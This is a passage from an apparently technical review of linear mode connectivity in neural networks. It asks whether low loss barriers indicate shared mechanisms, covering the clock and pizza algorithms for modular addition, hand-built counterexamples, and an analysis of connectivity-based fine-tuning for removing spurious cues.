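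Linear connectivity of the features at every layer is also not necessary for two networks to share a mechanism, unless their units are in matching order. The small network that computes x and its copy with swapped units share a mechanism, but averaging their weights gives a network whose features are zero, while the average of their features is not zero.

In *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity*, Chen, Zhou and Yan (2023) draw a stronger conclusion from linear connectivity. They state that if two networks, A and B, are linearly connected after reordering, their features are functionally equivalent. By this they mean that each layer has an invertible transformation such that feeding B's transformed features into A's next layer gives B's features at that next layer, transformed in turn.

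Even if that is correct, the definition is too loose to show that two networks share a mechanism. Suppose the last hidden layer of both networks holds the cues x₁ and x₂, and A outputs the first value while B outputs the second. Swapping the two values is an invertible transformation, and A's output layer produces B's output when given B's swapped features. The features are therefore functionally equivalent under the definition, although A relies on x₁ and B on x₂.

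Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Chen, Zhou and Yan tested networks known to differ in a heuristic or a planted cue. Measuring LLFC between the BERT clusters, or between classifiers before and after they stop using a box, would show whether LLFC separates them any better than the barrier does.

### Networks fine-tuned on different tasks

Networks that learn different tasks are a more demanding test. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained network on different datasets. They trained a network on MNIST digits and fine-tuned each copy on digits rotated by a different angle. They also trained a ResNet-18 on five classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned each copy on five other classes. Finally, they used published image and text transformers that other researchers had fine-tuned on various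 tasks.

The mixture's features again matched the blend in both length and direction, so c was close to 1. They call this stronger form of LLFC cross-task linearity. They also report that the pairs satisfied LLFC without being linearly connected, but whether the pairs count as connected depends on the definition. Theirs requires the two networks to have about the same loss on one task, and networks trained for different tasks usually don't. Under the weighted barrier, exact linearity at the output would mean no barrier on either task, even if the loss climbed steeply from one network to the other.

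Zhou, Chen and colleagues then varied how they trained ResNet-18. More epochs of pre-training brought the mixture's features closer to the blend, and so did replacing part of the fine-tuning data with pre-training data. The length of fine-tuning mattered little. Making the two fine-tuning datasets more similar, by moving examples from one to the other, also hardly changed the match. If LLFC reflected what the two networks had learned in common, the match should have improved. This result supports the previous section's explanation that a shared start keeps the networks connected.

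They link the effect to the flatness of the landscape and the distance between the two networks. One would expect this of any smooth function g of the weights. Its value on the line differs from the blend of its endpoint values by at most

½·α(1−α)·M·‖θA − θB‖²,

where M limits how sharply g bends along the line. Halving the distance cuts this limit to a quarter. Two copies that stay near their starting point can therefore satisfy LLFC almost regardless of what each has learned.

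Zhou, Chen and colleagues took two copies of an image transformer, ViT-B/32, each fine-tuned on a different task, and averaged their features at the ninth block of layers. They passed the average through the remaining blocks of the pre-trained model, and this hybrid performed well on both tasks. When they used the features of only one copy, the hybrid could do only that copy's task, so the copies did have different abilities. In a larger transformer, they subtracted the features that fine-tuning on a task had added. Accuracy on that task dropped sharply, while accuracy on the pre-training task stayed nearly constant.

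They extend their result from pairs to larger groups of networks by conjecturing that cross-task linearity is transitive, so that if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. This cannot be true of networks in general. One counterexample is a network with no ReLU that outputs v·w·x, with three settings of (w, v): A = (1, 1), B = (1, −1) and C = (−1, −1). A and B differ only in v, and B and C only in w, so cross-task linearity holds exactly for both pairs. But halfway between A and C both weights are zero, so the output is zero, although A and C each output x. The conjecture may still hold for fine-tuned copies that remain close together, the only networks it is based on.

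### A low barrier for the opposite reason

LLFC explains linear connectivity by saying that the two networks are alike enough for the mismatch to vanish. The very wide networks that Ito and colleagues averaged without reordering do not fit this explanation, because the two networks hardly interfere with each other. In terms of weights and features, this means that

WAHB ≈ 0 and WBHA ≈ 0.

They call this reciprocal orthogonality. In the earlier formula for the mixture's pre-activations, the middle term then disappears and α²WAHA + (1−α)²WBHB remains. If ReLU also acts linearly, every further layer multiplies A's part by α again and B's part by 1−α. The features in layer l are therefore

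αˡHA + (1−α)ˡHB.

At the midpoint this gives the shrunken average described earlier, so the mixture predicts the same labels as an ensemble of the two networks. Away from the midpoint the network with the larger share soon dominates. These are the shares of A in the mixture's features at α = 0.75:

| Layer | Under LLFC | Under reciprocal orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% |
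| 5 | 75% | 99.6% |

Ito and colleagues present this as linear connectivity without LLFC, but their evidence that LLFC is absent is indirect. They ran the cosine test only at the midpoint, where the two patterns agree up to scale. They rule out LLFC because commutativity fails in every layer but the first, but commutativity and weak additivity are only known to be sufficient for LLFC, and nobody has shown them to be necessary. The case is stronger if reciprocal orthogonality holds exactly. HA and HB then cannot point in the same direction, since B's next layer would respond to one and not the other, so the two patterns must differ everywhere between the endpoints except at the midpoint. Real networks satisfy reciprocal orthogonality only approximately, so a cosine test at α = 0.25 would test for LLFC directly.

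If they are right, a barrier can vanish in two opposite ways. Commutativity is easiest to satisfy when the two sets of weights are close. Reciprocal orthogonality requires the weights to be nearly unrelated, because each network's layers must ignore the other network's features, and if the networks were identical, they would then ignore their own. A low barrier that arises in the second way is therefore little evidence that the networks rely on a shared cue.

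In a control experiment, Ito and colleagues moved one network's weights in a random direction by the distance between the two networks. In wide networks, this did not noticeably worsen accuracy or loss. They argue that this flatness does not explain the linear connectivity between the two networks, because the features of two separately trained networks resembled each other much less than those of a network and its randomly shifted copy.

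Ito and colleagues later used the permutation method with which they had combined a digit classifier and a clothing classifier to combine two CIFAR-10 classifiers. They trained one on five of the classes and the other on the remaining five, so each of the five outputs stood for two classes. They again added the two sets of weights, which avoids the shrinkage that averaging causes. For ResNet-20 at 16 times the usual width, the sum reached 83.25% accuracy on all the test images, compared with 79.51% for an ensemble of the two networks. Weight matching, which looks for similar units, did worse here than averaging without any reordering. The results show that networks trained on different tasks can be combined into one set of weights, but they do not measure a barrier, because the sums are not points on the line between the networks.

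### Stitching and single layers

Stitching tests directly whether one network can use the other's features. Zhou and colleagues stitched pairs of spawned networks together without the usual trained connecting layer. These are the test errors:

| Network | Original networks | Best join | Worst join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, MNIST | 1.90% and 1.77% | 1.92% | 2.69% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.87% and 7.10% | 6.88% | 11.84% |
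| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.69% and 8.58% | 8.99% | 13.35% |

They describe the errors as close to those of the original networks and infer that the two networks encode similar information. The description fits the last layers of VGG-16, but at eight of the nine joins in ResNet-20 the error was about 2 to 5 percentage points higher than in the original networks. The two networks had also shared five epochs of training, and the test used only ordinary images.

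Lossless stitching in both directions is a stricter condition than commutativity. A's features can be stitched into B without loss if WB gives the same result for HA as for HB. If this holds in both directions, commutativity follows, but commutativity can also hold without it. For example, when WA = WB, commutativity holds even if the features differ in ways that matter to the next layer. Under reciprocal orthogonality, stitching should fail completely, because B's next layer maps A's features to almost zero. Stitching could therefore distinguish linearly connected networks that are alike from those that merely satisfy reciprocal orthogonality, much as late joins separated the BERT heuristic groups.

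Another option is to mix one layer at a time and keep all the others as they are in A. Zhou, Chen and colleagues cite work by Adilova and colleagues (2023) on layer-by-layer linear connectivity in federated learning, where many devices train copies of a network and a server combines them. The mismatch formula shows what this can detect in an ordinary ReLU network. The two endpoints are A and a copy of A with one layer taken from B. Every layer up to and including that one receives the same features in both networks, and every later layer has the same weights. At least one factor of (WA − WB)(HA − HB) is therefore zero in every layer, so only ReLU can cause a mismatch. If the mixed layer is the last one, there is no barrier.

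Attention layers are different because they multiply queries by keys, and both depend on the weights. This is how Tran and colleagues could find a barrier between transformers that differed in a single layer. In a plain ReLU network, most of the mismatch can come from differences in several layers at once, so two networks could have almost no barrier when any single layer is mixed but a high one when all the layers are mixed together.

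## What do networks with known algorithms show?

For a few small tasks, researchers have worked out a trained network's algorithm from its weights, or set the weights by hand to carry out a chosen algorithm. They can then check directly whether two networks work the same way, instead of inferring it from errors on changed inputs. No published study appears to have measured the barrier on the straight line between two networks whose algorithms were verified this way. For some of these networks, the barrier can be calculated by hand. Two networks with the same algorithm may or may not have a barrier between them, depending on how their units are aligned.

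Modular addition is the most studied of these tasks. With a modulus of 113, there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can test a network on every input. There are also several known ways to compute the answer.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking.

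The trained network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, so that counting from 0 to 112 goes round the circle k times. The attention layer and the hidden units then combine the two inputs using the identity

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. This gives the position of a + b on the circle. Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

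With a single frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong answers. For k = 1, the next number along scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network adds the scores from several frequencies, which widens the gap because they all peak together only at the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

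They tested this account by changing the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to that of random guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. They also replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, which reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Few other accounts of what a trained network computes have passed such direct tests.

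### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock algorithm, because adding angles is how we read a clock. They reported a second method in networks that add modulo 59. It starts with the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average of the points for a and b is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

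The second factor depends only on a + b. All pairs with the same sum therefore have averages on one line through the centre of the circle, and the network has to work out which line a point is on. These lines cut the disc into slices, hence the name "pizza". The resulting scores are

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. The clock needs to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute.

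The extra factor is also the pizza algorithm's weakness. On a circle of 12 numbers, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so the algorithm gives the same result for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with fixed, uniform attention (Model A) to one with ordinary attention (Model B):

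| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity: how similarly the scores respond to changes in the two inputs (1 = identically) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance: how little the right answer's score depends on a − b (near 0 = strong dependence) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The pizza formula predicts that the first measure is high and the second is low, as in Model A. When one circle was isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in Model A's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

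"The Clock and the Pizza" also "interpolates" between its two models, but by changing the architecture rather than by linearly interpolating trained weights. It varies a setting that controls how much of the ordinary attention remains, and trains a new network at each value. The networks switched from pizza to clock as attention increased, and wider networks switched at higher attention. Some seemed to use the clock on one circle and the pizza on another. These results show which algorithm training finds, but not how the loss changes between two trained networks.

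Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained represented the numbers as circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms of those networks for later work.

### Two algorithms or one?

Two studies from 2025 dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both follow the same general plan, and that networks without attention follow it too. In this plan, each hidden unit has a frequency and is active only when the answer falls within a group of numbers close together on that frequency's circle. Combining several frequencies narrows the answer to one number.

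They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In their view, the clock and the pizza are like two versions of a computer program that differ only in how they store the same data.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the values entering the hidden units of a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For a single frequency, the values formed the same flat disc in both networks, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. A clock should produce a circle at this stage, because it keeps only the angle of a + b. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

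Their proof assumes that each hidden unit receives one wave in a plus one wave in b, with no product of the two. They report that this is almost always true in the networks they trained. Nanda and colleagues had instead fitted the attention heads and most hidden units with formulas that include such products. More careful measurement could settle this part of the dispute.

As with networks that use different frequencies, whether Models A and B share an algorithm depends on how finely we describe it. Even if their hidden units receive the same disc, their scores still depend on a − b to different degrees. They therefore share an algorithm if we describe only the general plan, but not if we include how the scores depend on a − b.

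Model A and Model B can be joined by a straight line in Model B's weight space. Setting an ordinary transformer's query and key weights to zero makes its attention uniform, so Model A corresponds to a point in that space once its other weights are rescaled. Nobody appears to have measured the loss along that line.

### What researchers have measured so far

The closest measurement is of a curved path. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of two-layer transformers, with different random initial weights, to add modulo 97. They then searched for a low-loss path between the two networks by moving one group of weights at a time. On the full set of sums, the loss stayed below 0.0015 along the path and accuracy stayed above 99.85%. Ten repetitions gave similar results. They conjecture that all good solutions to this task form one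 connected region, which they distinguish from linear connectivity.

As with image classifiers, a curved path is weak evidence about whether two networks share an algorithm. Tracking the frequencies along the path would be more informative. If the two endpoints use different frequencies, the networks in between must switch from one set to the other without making mistakes.

*Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that translates programs into transformer weights, so the network's algorithm is known without having to work out what training produced. The programs are written in RASP, a small programming language built from the operations a transformer can perform.

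Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, compiled two programs for the same rule, reporting whether the previous symbol is "a" and the current one is "b". One program computes the answer directly, and the other computes it in separate steps. They agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four symbols, so comparing their answers on these sequences cannot tell the programs apart.

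Lžičař then asked whether a test of the network's internal directions could identify an intermediate step. He removed the two directions that the compiler had used for a step, recorded how the outputs changed, and measured how well different pairs of directions accounted for the change, with zero error meaning a perfect account. The compiler's own pair had essentially zero error, while pairs from the wrong steps had errors of at least 0.67. The best of 500 random pairs came close, with errors of 0.009 to 0.058, and at the final output step all 500 did as well as the right pair. The test therefore works only for intermediate steps, and it requires knowing the compiler's directions in advance, because removing them produces the change to be explained. It does not involve mixing weights.

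Measuring a barrier between compiled programs can be difficult because a straight line exists only between networks of the same shape, and two programs may compile to networks of different sizes. One would have to pad the smaller network with unused units and layers, and the barrier could depend on where the padding went. Sun and Toneva note that compiled transformers often have more layers than they need and much wider embeddings than trained ones. *Tracr* also warns that findings in compiled models may not carry over to trained ones, partly because the compiler stores every variable in separate directions. A better place to start would be the collection of 86 compiled programs that Sun and Toneva describe, which is meant to be more realistic.

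### An example with five numbers

The dependence on layout is easiest to see in a network small enough to calculate by hand. Let it add modulo 5, and let it represent each number t by a point on a circle, written as a complex number:

E(t) = cos(2πkt/5) + i·sin(2πkt/5).

Multiplying two such numbers adds their angles, and taking the conjugate (conj) reverses an angle. The network scores a candidate answer c by the real part of E(a)E(b)·conj(E(c)), which equals cos(2πk(a+b−c)/5). This is a clock with one frequency. Network A uses k = 1 and network B uses k = 2:

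| a + b − c (mod 5) | 0 | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in A | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| Score in B | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 |

Networks A and B both get all 25 sums right, and both score the right answer 0.691 higher than the runner-up. They run the same algorithm, since B treats the number t exactly as A treats 2t.

The architecture could instead have two slots, each with room for one complex number per input, and add their scores. Each network needs only one slot, and the other is zero. Swapping B's slots does not change its function, so we can choose whether A and B use the same slot or different ones.

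If they use the same slot, the midpoint network represents t by M(t), the average of the two points:

| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of M(t) | 1 | 0.809 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.809 |
| Angle of M(t) | 0° | 108° | 216° | 144° | 252° |

To add a and b, the midpoint network adds their angles and outputs the c whose point M(c) reaches furthest in the direction of the total angle. M(2) and M(3) lie on the straight line between M(1) and M(4), so either M(1) or M(4) always reaches further than they do. The network therefore never outputs 2 or 3, and it gets the ten sums equal to 2 or 3 wrong. The five sums equal to 0 all have a total angle of 0°, and the network gets them right. It also gets four of the five sums equal to 1 right, which have a total angle of 108°, but 3 + 3 has a total angle of 288°, and the network outputs 4. By symmetry, it gets four of the sums equal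 to 4 right and outputs 1 for 2 + 2. In total, it gets 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 of the 25 sums right.

If A and B use different slots, the midpoint network contains both circles at half size. Each score multiplies three of these halved numbers, so the midpoint's scores are an eighth of A's score plus an eighth of B's. The right answer gets (1 + 1)/8 = 0.25, and every wrong answer gets (0.309 − 0.809)/8 = −0.0625. The midpoint gets all 25 sums right, but the margin shrinks from 0.691 to 0.3125.

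The table adds the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, averaged over all the sums:

| Network | Sums right | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 25 | 0.846 |
| Midpoint, same slot | 13 | 1.393 |
| Midpoint, different slots | 25 | 1.368 |
| Random guessing | 5 on average | 1.609 |

The two midpoints have almost equally high losses. Multiplying the different-slot midpoint's scores by 4 turns them into the average of A's and B's scores and lowers its loss to 0.764, below that of either original network. The same-slot midpoint can't be repaired this way, because rescaling never changes which answer has the highest score.

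Weight matching gives a tie between the two layouts, because the squared distance between A and B is 10 in both. With different slots, it is 5 + 5 = 10, because each network has five points of length 1 where the other has zeros. With the same slot, the squared distances between corresponding points add up to 0 + 1.382 + 3.618 + 3.618 + 1.382 = 10. Matching the slots' outputs E(a)E(b) also gives a tie, at 50 for each layout. Reversing the direction of B's circle leaves B's scores unchanged and gives two more layouts, but these also have a squared distance of 10 and again give 13 and 25 right answers.

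A and B use the same algorithm, but whether accuracy drops on the line between them depends on a choice that the usual alignment methods make arbitrarily. Pairing A's occupied slot with B's empty one preserves accuracy because it keeps the two networks separate, as in the very wide networks that Ito and colleagues mixed. A clock in one slot and a pizza in the other would also give the right answer at the midpoint, because both algorithms score that answer highest. Full accuracy along the line would therefore not show that the two networks shared an algorithm.

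Trained networks may not have empty slots. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the embedding could hold many more circles than the six it contains, but most of the 512 hidden units are tied to a particular frequency. Two such networks with different frequencies would have to share hidden units.

### A pair that no ordering connects

In the five-number example, one ordering preserves accuracy. A pair of networks that Ainsworth and colleagues constructed has no such ordering. The task is to say "yes" when x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive, where both lie between −1 and 1. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU units, and both compute exactly the same function:

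f(x) = −relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂),

which is zero when the answer is "yes" and negative otherwise. Network A applies the cut-off for x₂ in its first layer and the one for x₁ in its second, while B does the reverse.

Two layers of two units can be ordered in only four ways, so we can try them all:

| Units of B that we swap | Output at the midpoint | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 for every input | 75% |
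| Second layer | −1 for every input | 75% |
| First layer | −relu(x₁ − x₂) | 75% |
| Both layers | −relu(x₁ − x₂) | 75% |

In the first two cases, the midpoint network always outputs "no", which is correct for three quarters of the inputs. In the other two, it outputs "yes" whenever x₂ is at least x₁, which is too often. Rescaling the units cannot remove the barrier either. For any ordering and scale, there is a point on the line where the first layer passes on at most one combination of x₁ and x₂, which isn't enough to solve the task.

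These two networks give the same output for every input, so they are mechanistically similar by Lubana and colleagues' definition. The barrier between them therefore shows that hand-built networks can be mechanistically similar without being linearly connected. On a stricter standard, one could object that the two networks have different circuits because they apply the two cut-offs in a different order.

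### What a decisive study needs

A study of trained networks would have to verify the algorithm in both networks of every pair. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes a suitable check for addition modulo 31. It ranks the 15 possible frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, then measures accuracy after keeping only the strongest ones or removing them. As a control, it repeats this with the same number of random frequencies, averaging accuracy over 20 draws.

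Finding a few strong frequencies in a network does not show that it has learned to add. Tian and colleagues trained networks on a data split that kept a + b and b + a together, and these networks never learned to add unseen pairs. Some frequencies were still stronger than others, though less clearly than in the successful networks.

Failing to find a pattern isn't conclusive either. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all the frequencies, which *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes to analysing them with waves suited to addition. With waves suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remained, and the networks turned out to convert multiplication into addition.

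After verifying the circuits, researchers could sort the pairs into three groups: same algorithm with the same frequencies, same algorithm with different frequencies, and different algorithms. Comparing the first two groups would show how much of a barrier comes from the frequencies alone.

The search for an alignment should be as exhaustive as possible, since any single alignment gives only an upper bound on the barrier. Networks with few enough units to try every order are therefore preferable. In larger networks, researchers could use the verified circuit to line up frequencies deliberately, once in shared units and once in separate ones, and report both results. The search should also include rescaling, because *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the barrier between two solutions can be arbitrarily large without it.

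Each pair also needs its own alignment. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) aligned two networks to a third and found much higher barriers between the two than when it aligned them directly to each other. To check the alignment method, one could reorder and rescale the units in a copy of a network without changing what it computes, then confirm that the search brings the barrier between the copy and the original back to zero.

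Finally, the study should report both loss and accuracy. Kiss and colleagues define an accuracy barrier by comparing the lowest accuracy on the line with the average accuracy of the two endpoints. In the five-number example, the barrier at the midpoint is 48 percentage points for one layout and zero for the other, while the losses differ by only 0.025. Loss after rescaling the outputs would also be useful, because trained networks can have losses as low as 10⁻⁷ on this task, so a mixture that gets every sum right could still have a loss thousands of times higher than either endpoint.

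Such a study would not take much computing. Tian and colleagues report that training one network on addition modulo 97 takes about 25 minutes on a single graphics card.

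## Can forcing a barrier make a network give up a spurious cue?

In the planted-box experiments, networks that stayed linearly connected to their starting point during fine-tuning kept using the box. Lubana and colleagues therefore developed connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), which deliberately creates a barrier between the old network and the new one. On CIFAR-10, CBFT removed nearly all reliance on the box and kept most of the network's ability to recognise objects, but on CIFAR-100 it removed only part of the reliance. On Dominoes, the barrier alone made the network worse at classifying images containing a garment, whether or not the garment matched the class.

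### The loss that CBFT minimises

CBFT starts from a network with weights θC that relies on the cue, and trains a copy with weights θ. It uses two sets of images: the original training set, where some or most images carry the cue, and 2,500 clean images without it. The copy's training lowers this sum:

L = CE(clean; θ) + average over α of |1 − CE(original; αθC + (1−α)θ)| + (1/K) Σₖ ‖hₖ(original) − hₖ(clean)‖²

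CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. K is the number of classes, and hₖ is the average output of the last hidden layer over the images of class k.

The clean-image term, CE(clean; θ), is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. It keeps the network accurate on plain images but does not discourage it from using the box.

The barrier term is the absolute difference between a ceiling of 1 and the loss on the original training images at a random point on the line between the old and new weights. If the loss at that point is 0.2, the term is 0.8, and training pushes the loss up. If the loss is 3, the term is 2, and training pushes it down. Without a ceiling, the optimiser could keep lowering the total by raising the loss at these points, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. A loss of 1 is moderate, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about 37%, while random guessing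 among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. Lubana and colleagues used the same ceiling in all their experiments and report that its exact value mattered little.

They draw α from a bell curve centred on 0.5, which is meant to put the barrier in the middle of the line. But the curve has a standard deviation of 0.5 and stops at 0 and 1, so it is nearly flat. About 22% of the draws fall in the quarter of the line nearest the new network, compared with 25% if every point were equally likely. Those draws also have the most influence, because a change in θ moves the mixture by 1−α times as much, and 1−α is largest near the new network.

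At α = 0 the mixture is the new network, so the barrier term also penalises that network for having too low a loss on the original training images. A true barrier is the mixture's loss minus the weighted average of the two networks' losses, but this term doesn't subtract that average. The term therefore pushes the new network both to raise a barrier and to do worse on images that mostly carry the cue.

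The invariance term pulls together the average features of each class in the two sets. Because it compares averages, it doesn't require the same photograph with and without a box. But a network can satisfy this term and still use the box. Suppose it produces its usual "cat" features for any image with a box in the cat position, and also for clean images of cats. The two averages agree, even though the network follows the box whenever there is one.

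None of the terms includes a box in the wrong position, so the network has to become insensitive to misplaced boxes without training on them.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 47,500 images, then applied each method to the result. These are the average test accuracies over three runs when 60% of the original images had a box:

| Method | Cue removed | Cue kept | Cue randomised | Image randomised |
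|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last layer retrained | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer retrained, then the whole network | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| CBFT | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
| Trained from scratch on the clean images | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.69% |

CBFT comes close to the idealised network that uses only the object, though it scores 1.6 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on plain images. The network trained from scratch also ignores the box, which it has never seen, but it gets many more plain images wrong, so CBFT must have kept much of what the original network had learned about objects. When 90% of the original images had a box, CBFT still reached 68.1% accuracy on images with the box in a random place.

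The comparison favours CBFT in one respect, because CBFT used the 47,500 original images as well as the 2,500 clean ones, while the other methods in the table fine-tuned on the clean images alone. At 60%, 19,000 of the original images also have no box, although the method assumes that nobody has sorted them out. Last-layer retraining is also at a disadvantage, because the new layer cannot learn that a box is unreliable when it is trained only on images without one. The results might have been different on data with randomly placed boxes.

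### Taking out one term at a time

Lubana and colleagues also trained versions of CBFT without the barrier term or without the invariance term. Both versions had access to the original images, so they are fairer comparisons than the methods above. These are the results with the cue on 60% of the images:

| Dataset and extra terms | Cue removed | Cue kept | Cue randomised | Image randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
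| CIFAR-10, both terms | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
| CIFAR-10, invariance only | 75.8% | 93.0% | 69.3% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10, barrier only | 73.4% | 69.4% | 68.8% | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-100, both terms | 42.7% | 65.0% | 36.4% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100, invariance only | 44.7% | 99.8% | 17.5% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100, barrier only | 43.2% | 59.4% | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| Dominoes, both terms | 72.0% | 64.9% | 67.5% | 9.9% |
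| Dominoes, invariance only | 77.1% | 94.9% | 63.2% | 32.7% |
| Dominoes, barrier only | 74.2% | 40.4% | 41.8% | 6.93% |

On CIFAR-10, either extra term alone raises accuracy with a random box to about 69%, so most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning does not require the barrier term. With only the invariance term, accuracy is 17 points higher with a correctly placed box than with none, so the network still uses the box when it helps. With only the barrier term, however, a correctly placed box slightly lowers accuracy.

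On CIFAR-100, nearly all of the improvement comes from the barrier term. The network trained with only the invariance term behaves much like one after ordinary fine-tuning, which scores 12.8% with a random box and 85.3% with a random image. We would expect this from a network that produces the right class features from the box. The network may also have had too few clean images to learn about the objects themselves, since the 2,500 images include only 25 per class, compared with 250 on CIFAR-10. Adding the invariance term to the barrier term made no difference when 60% of the images had the cue, but when 90% did, it raised accuracy with a random box from 15.9% to 23.2%.

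Even with both terms, the CIFAR-100 network still relies on the cue. It labels 65.0% of images correctly when the box indicates the correct class and 42.7% when there is no box. With the cue on 90% of the training images, these accuracies are 72.9% and 28.5%, and when a random picture replaces the one under the box, the network still predicts the box's class 46.0% of the time. Retraining the last layer and then the whole network reduced that 46.0% to 19.6%, but also made the network less accurate on plain images. Lubana and colleagues describe CBFT's features as "completely invariant" to the presence of cues, which is roughly true on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

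### What went wrong on Dominoes

On Dominoes, the barrier term alone produced a network that was 74.2% accurate on plain images but only 40.4% accurate when the matching garment was present. Lubana and colleagues say that the network became anti-correlated with the cue because this is an easy way to create a barrier, and that the invariance term prevents it.

The network seems to do badly whenever any garment is present, rather than avoiding the class the garment indicates. A network that avoided that class would nearly always be wrong with a matching garment. It would do well with a random one, because avoiding the garment's class would rule out a wrong answer about nine times in ten. Accuracy was instead almost the same with matching and random garments, at 40.4% and 41.8%. With the cue on 90% of the images, it was 21.2% and 20.9%, compared with 66% without a garment. The 6.93% in the last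 column of the table is a weak sign of avoidance, since it is a little below the 10% expected from guessing.

This failure fits the way the barrier term works. It rewards a high loss on the original images, while the clean-image term rewards a low loss on clean ones. The two sets differ mainly in whether a garment is present, so the network can satisfy both terms by recognising objects in clean images and failing when a garment is present. The invariance term blocks this solution by requiring images with and without garments to produce the same average features. Adding it raises accuracy with a matching garment to 64.9%.

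The barrier term therefore moves the network away from its old strategy but doesn't favor better replacements over worse ones. A network that ignores the garment and one that fails whenever a garment appears can both be separated from the old weights by a region of high loss.

### What CBFT says about the conjecture

Lubana and colleagues regard the success of CBFT as further support for their conjecture that two networks without a linear connection must use different mechanisms. The support is indirect, because they do not report the barriers between the original networks and the fine-tuned ones. The barrier term pushes the loss along the line toward 1, but it competes with the other terms, and we don't know how close to 1 the loss came.

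The same measurement would be useful for the networks trained with only the invariance term. On CIFAR-10, these networks reached 69.3% accuracy with a random box, compared with 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, so their behaviour changed a good deal even though the loss had no term encouraging a barrier. If they were linearly connected to the originals, they would be clear counterexamples to the claim that a low barrier guarantees a shared mechanism. If a barrier had appeared anyway, it would be stronger evidence of a link between barriers and mechanisms than one the loss was designed to produce.

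Forcing a barrier does not guarantee a new mechanism either. CBFT does not align the units before it computes the loss on the line, and rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights can create a barrier without changing the network's output. Gradient descent could therefore, in principle, lower the barrier term just by rescaling. Only the changed responses to the test images show that it did something else here.

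### Does the old behaviour stay gone?

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) presents CBFT as a promising way to move a network from spurious features to true ones by changing only part of its weights. CBFT uses a small clean dataset, but nothing in its loss limits how many weights change.

Later work has mostly asked whether a behaviour that training has removed can easily return, which Lubana and colleagues did not test. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) took models that could count one symbol and fine-tuned them to count another. Probes showed that the original ability persisted. When the fine-tuning data contained a spurious shortcut, some models learned only a thin "wrapper" that exploited it, but models that had seen enough of the new symbol in pre-training avoided the shortcut. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025)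 cites several such studies as evidence that current fine-tuning methods mostly make shallow changes, which further training may easily undo.

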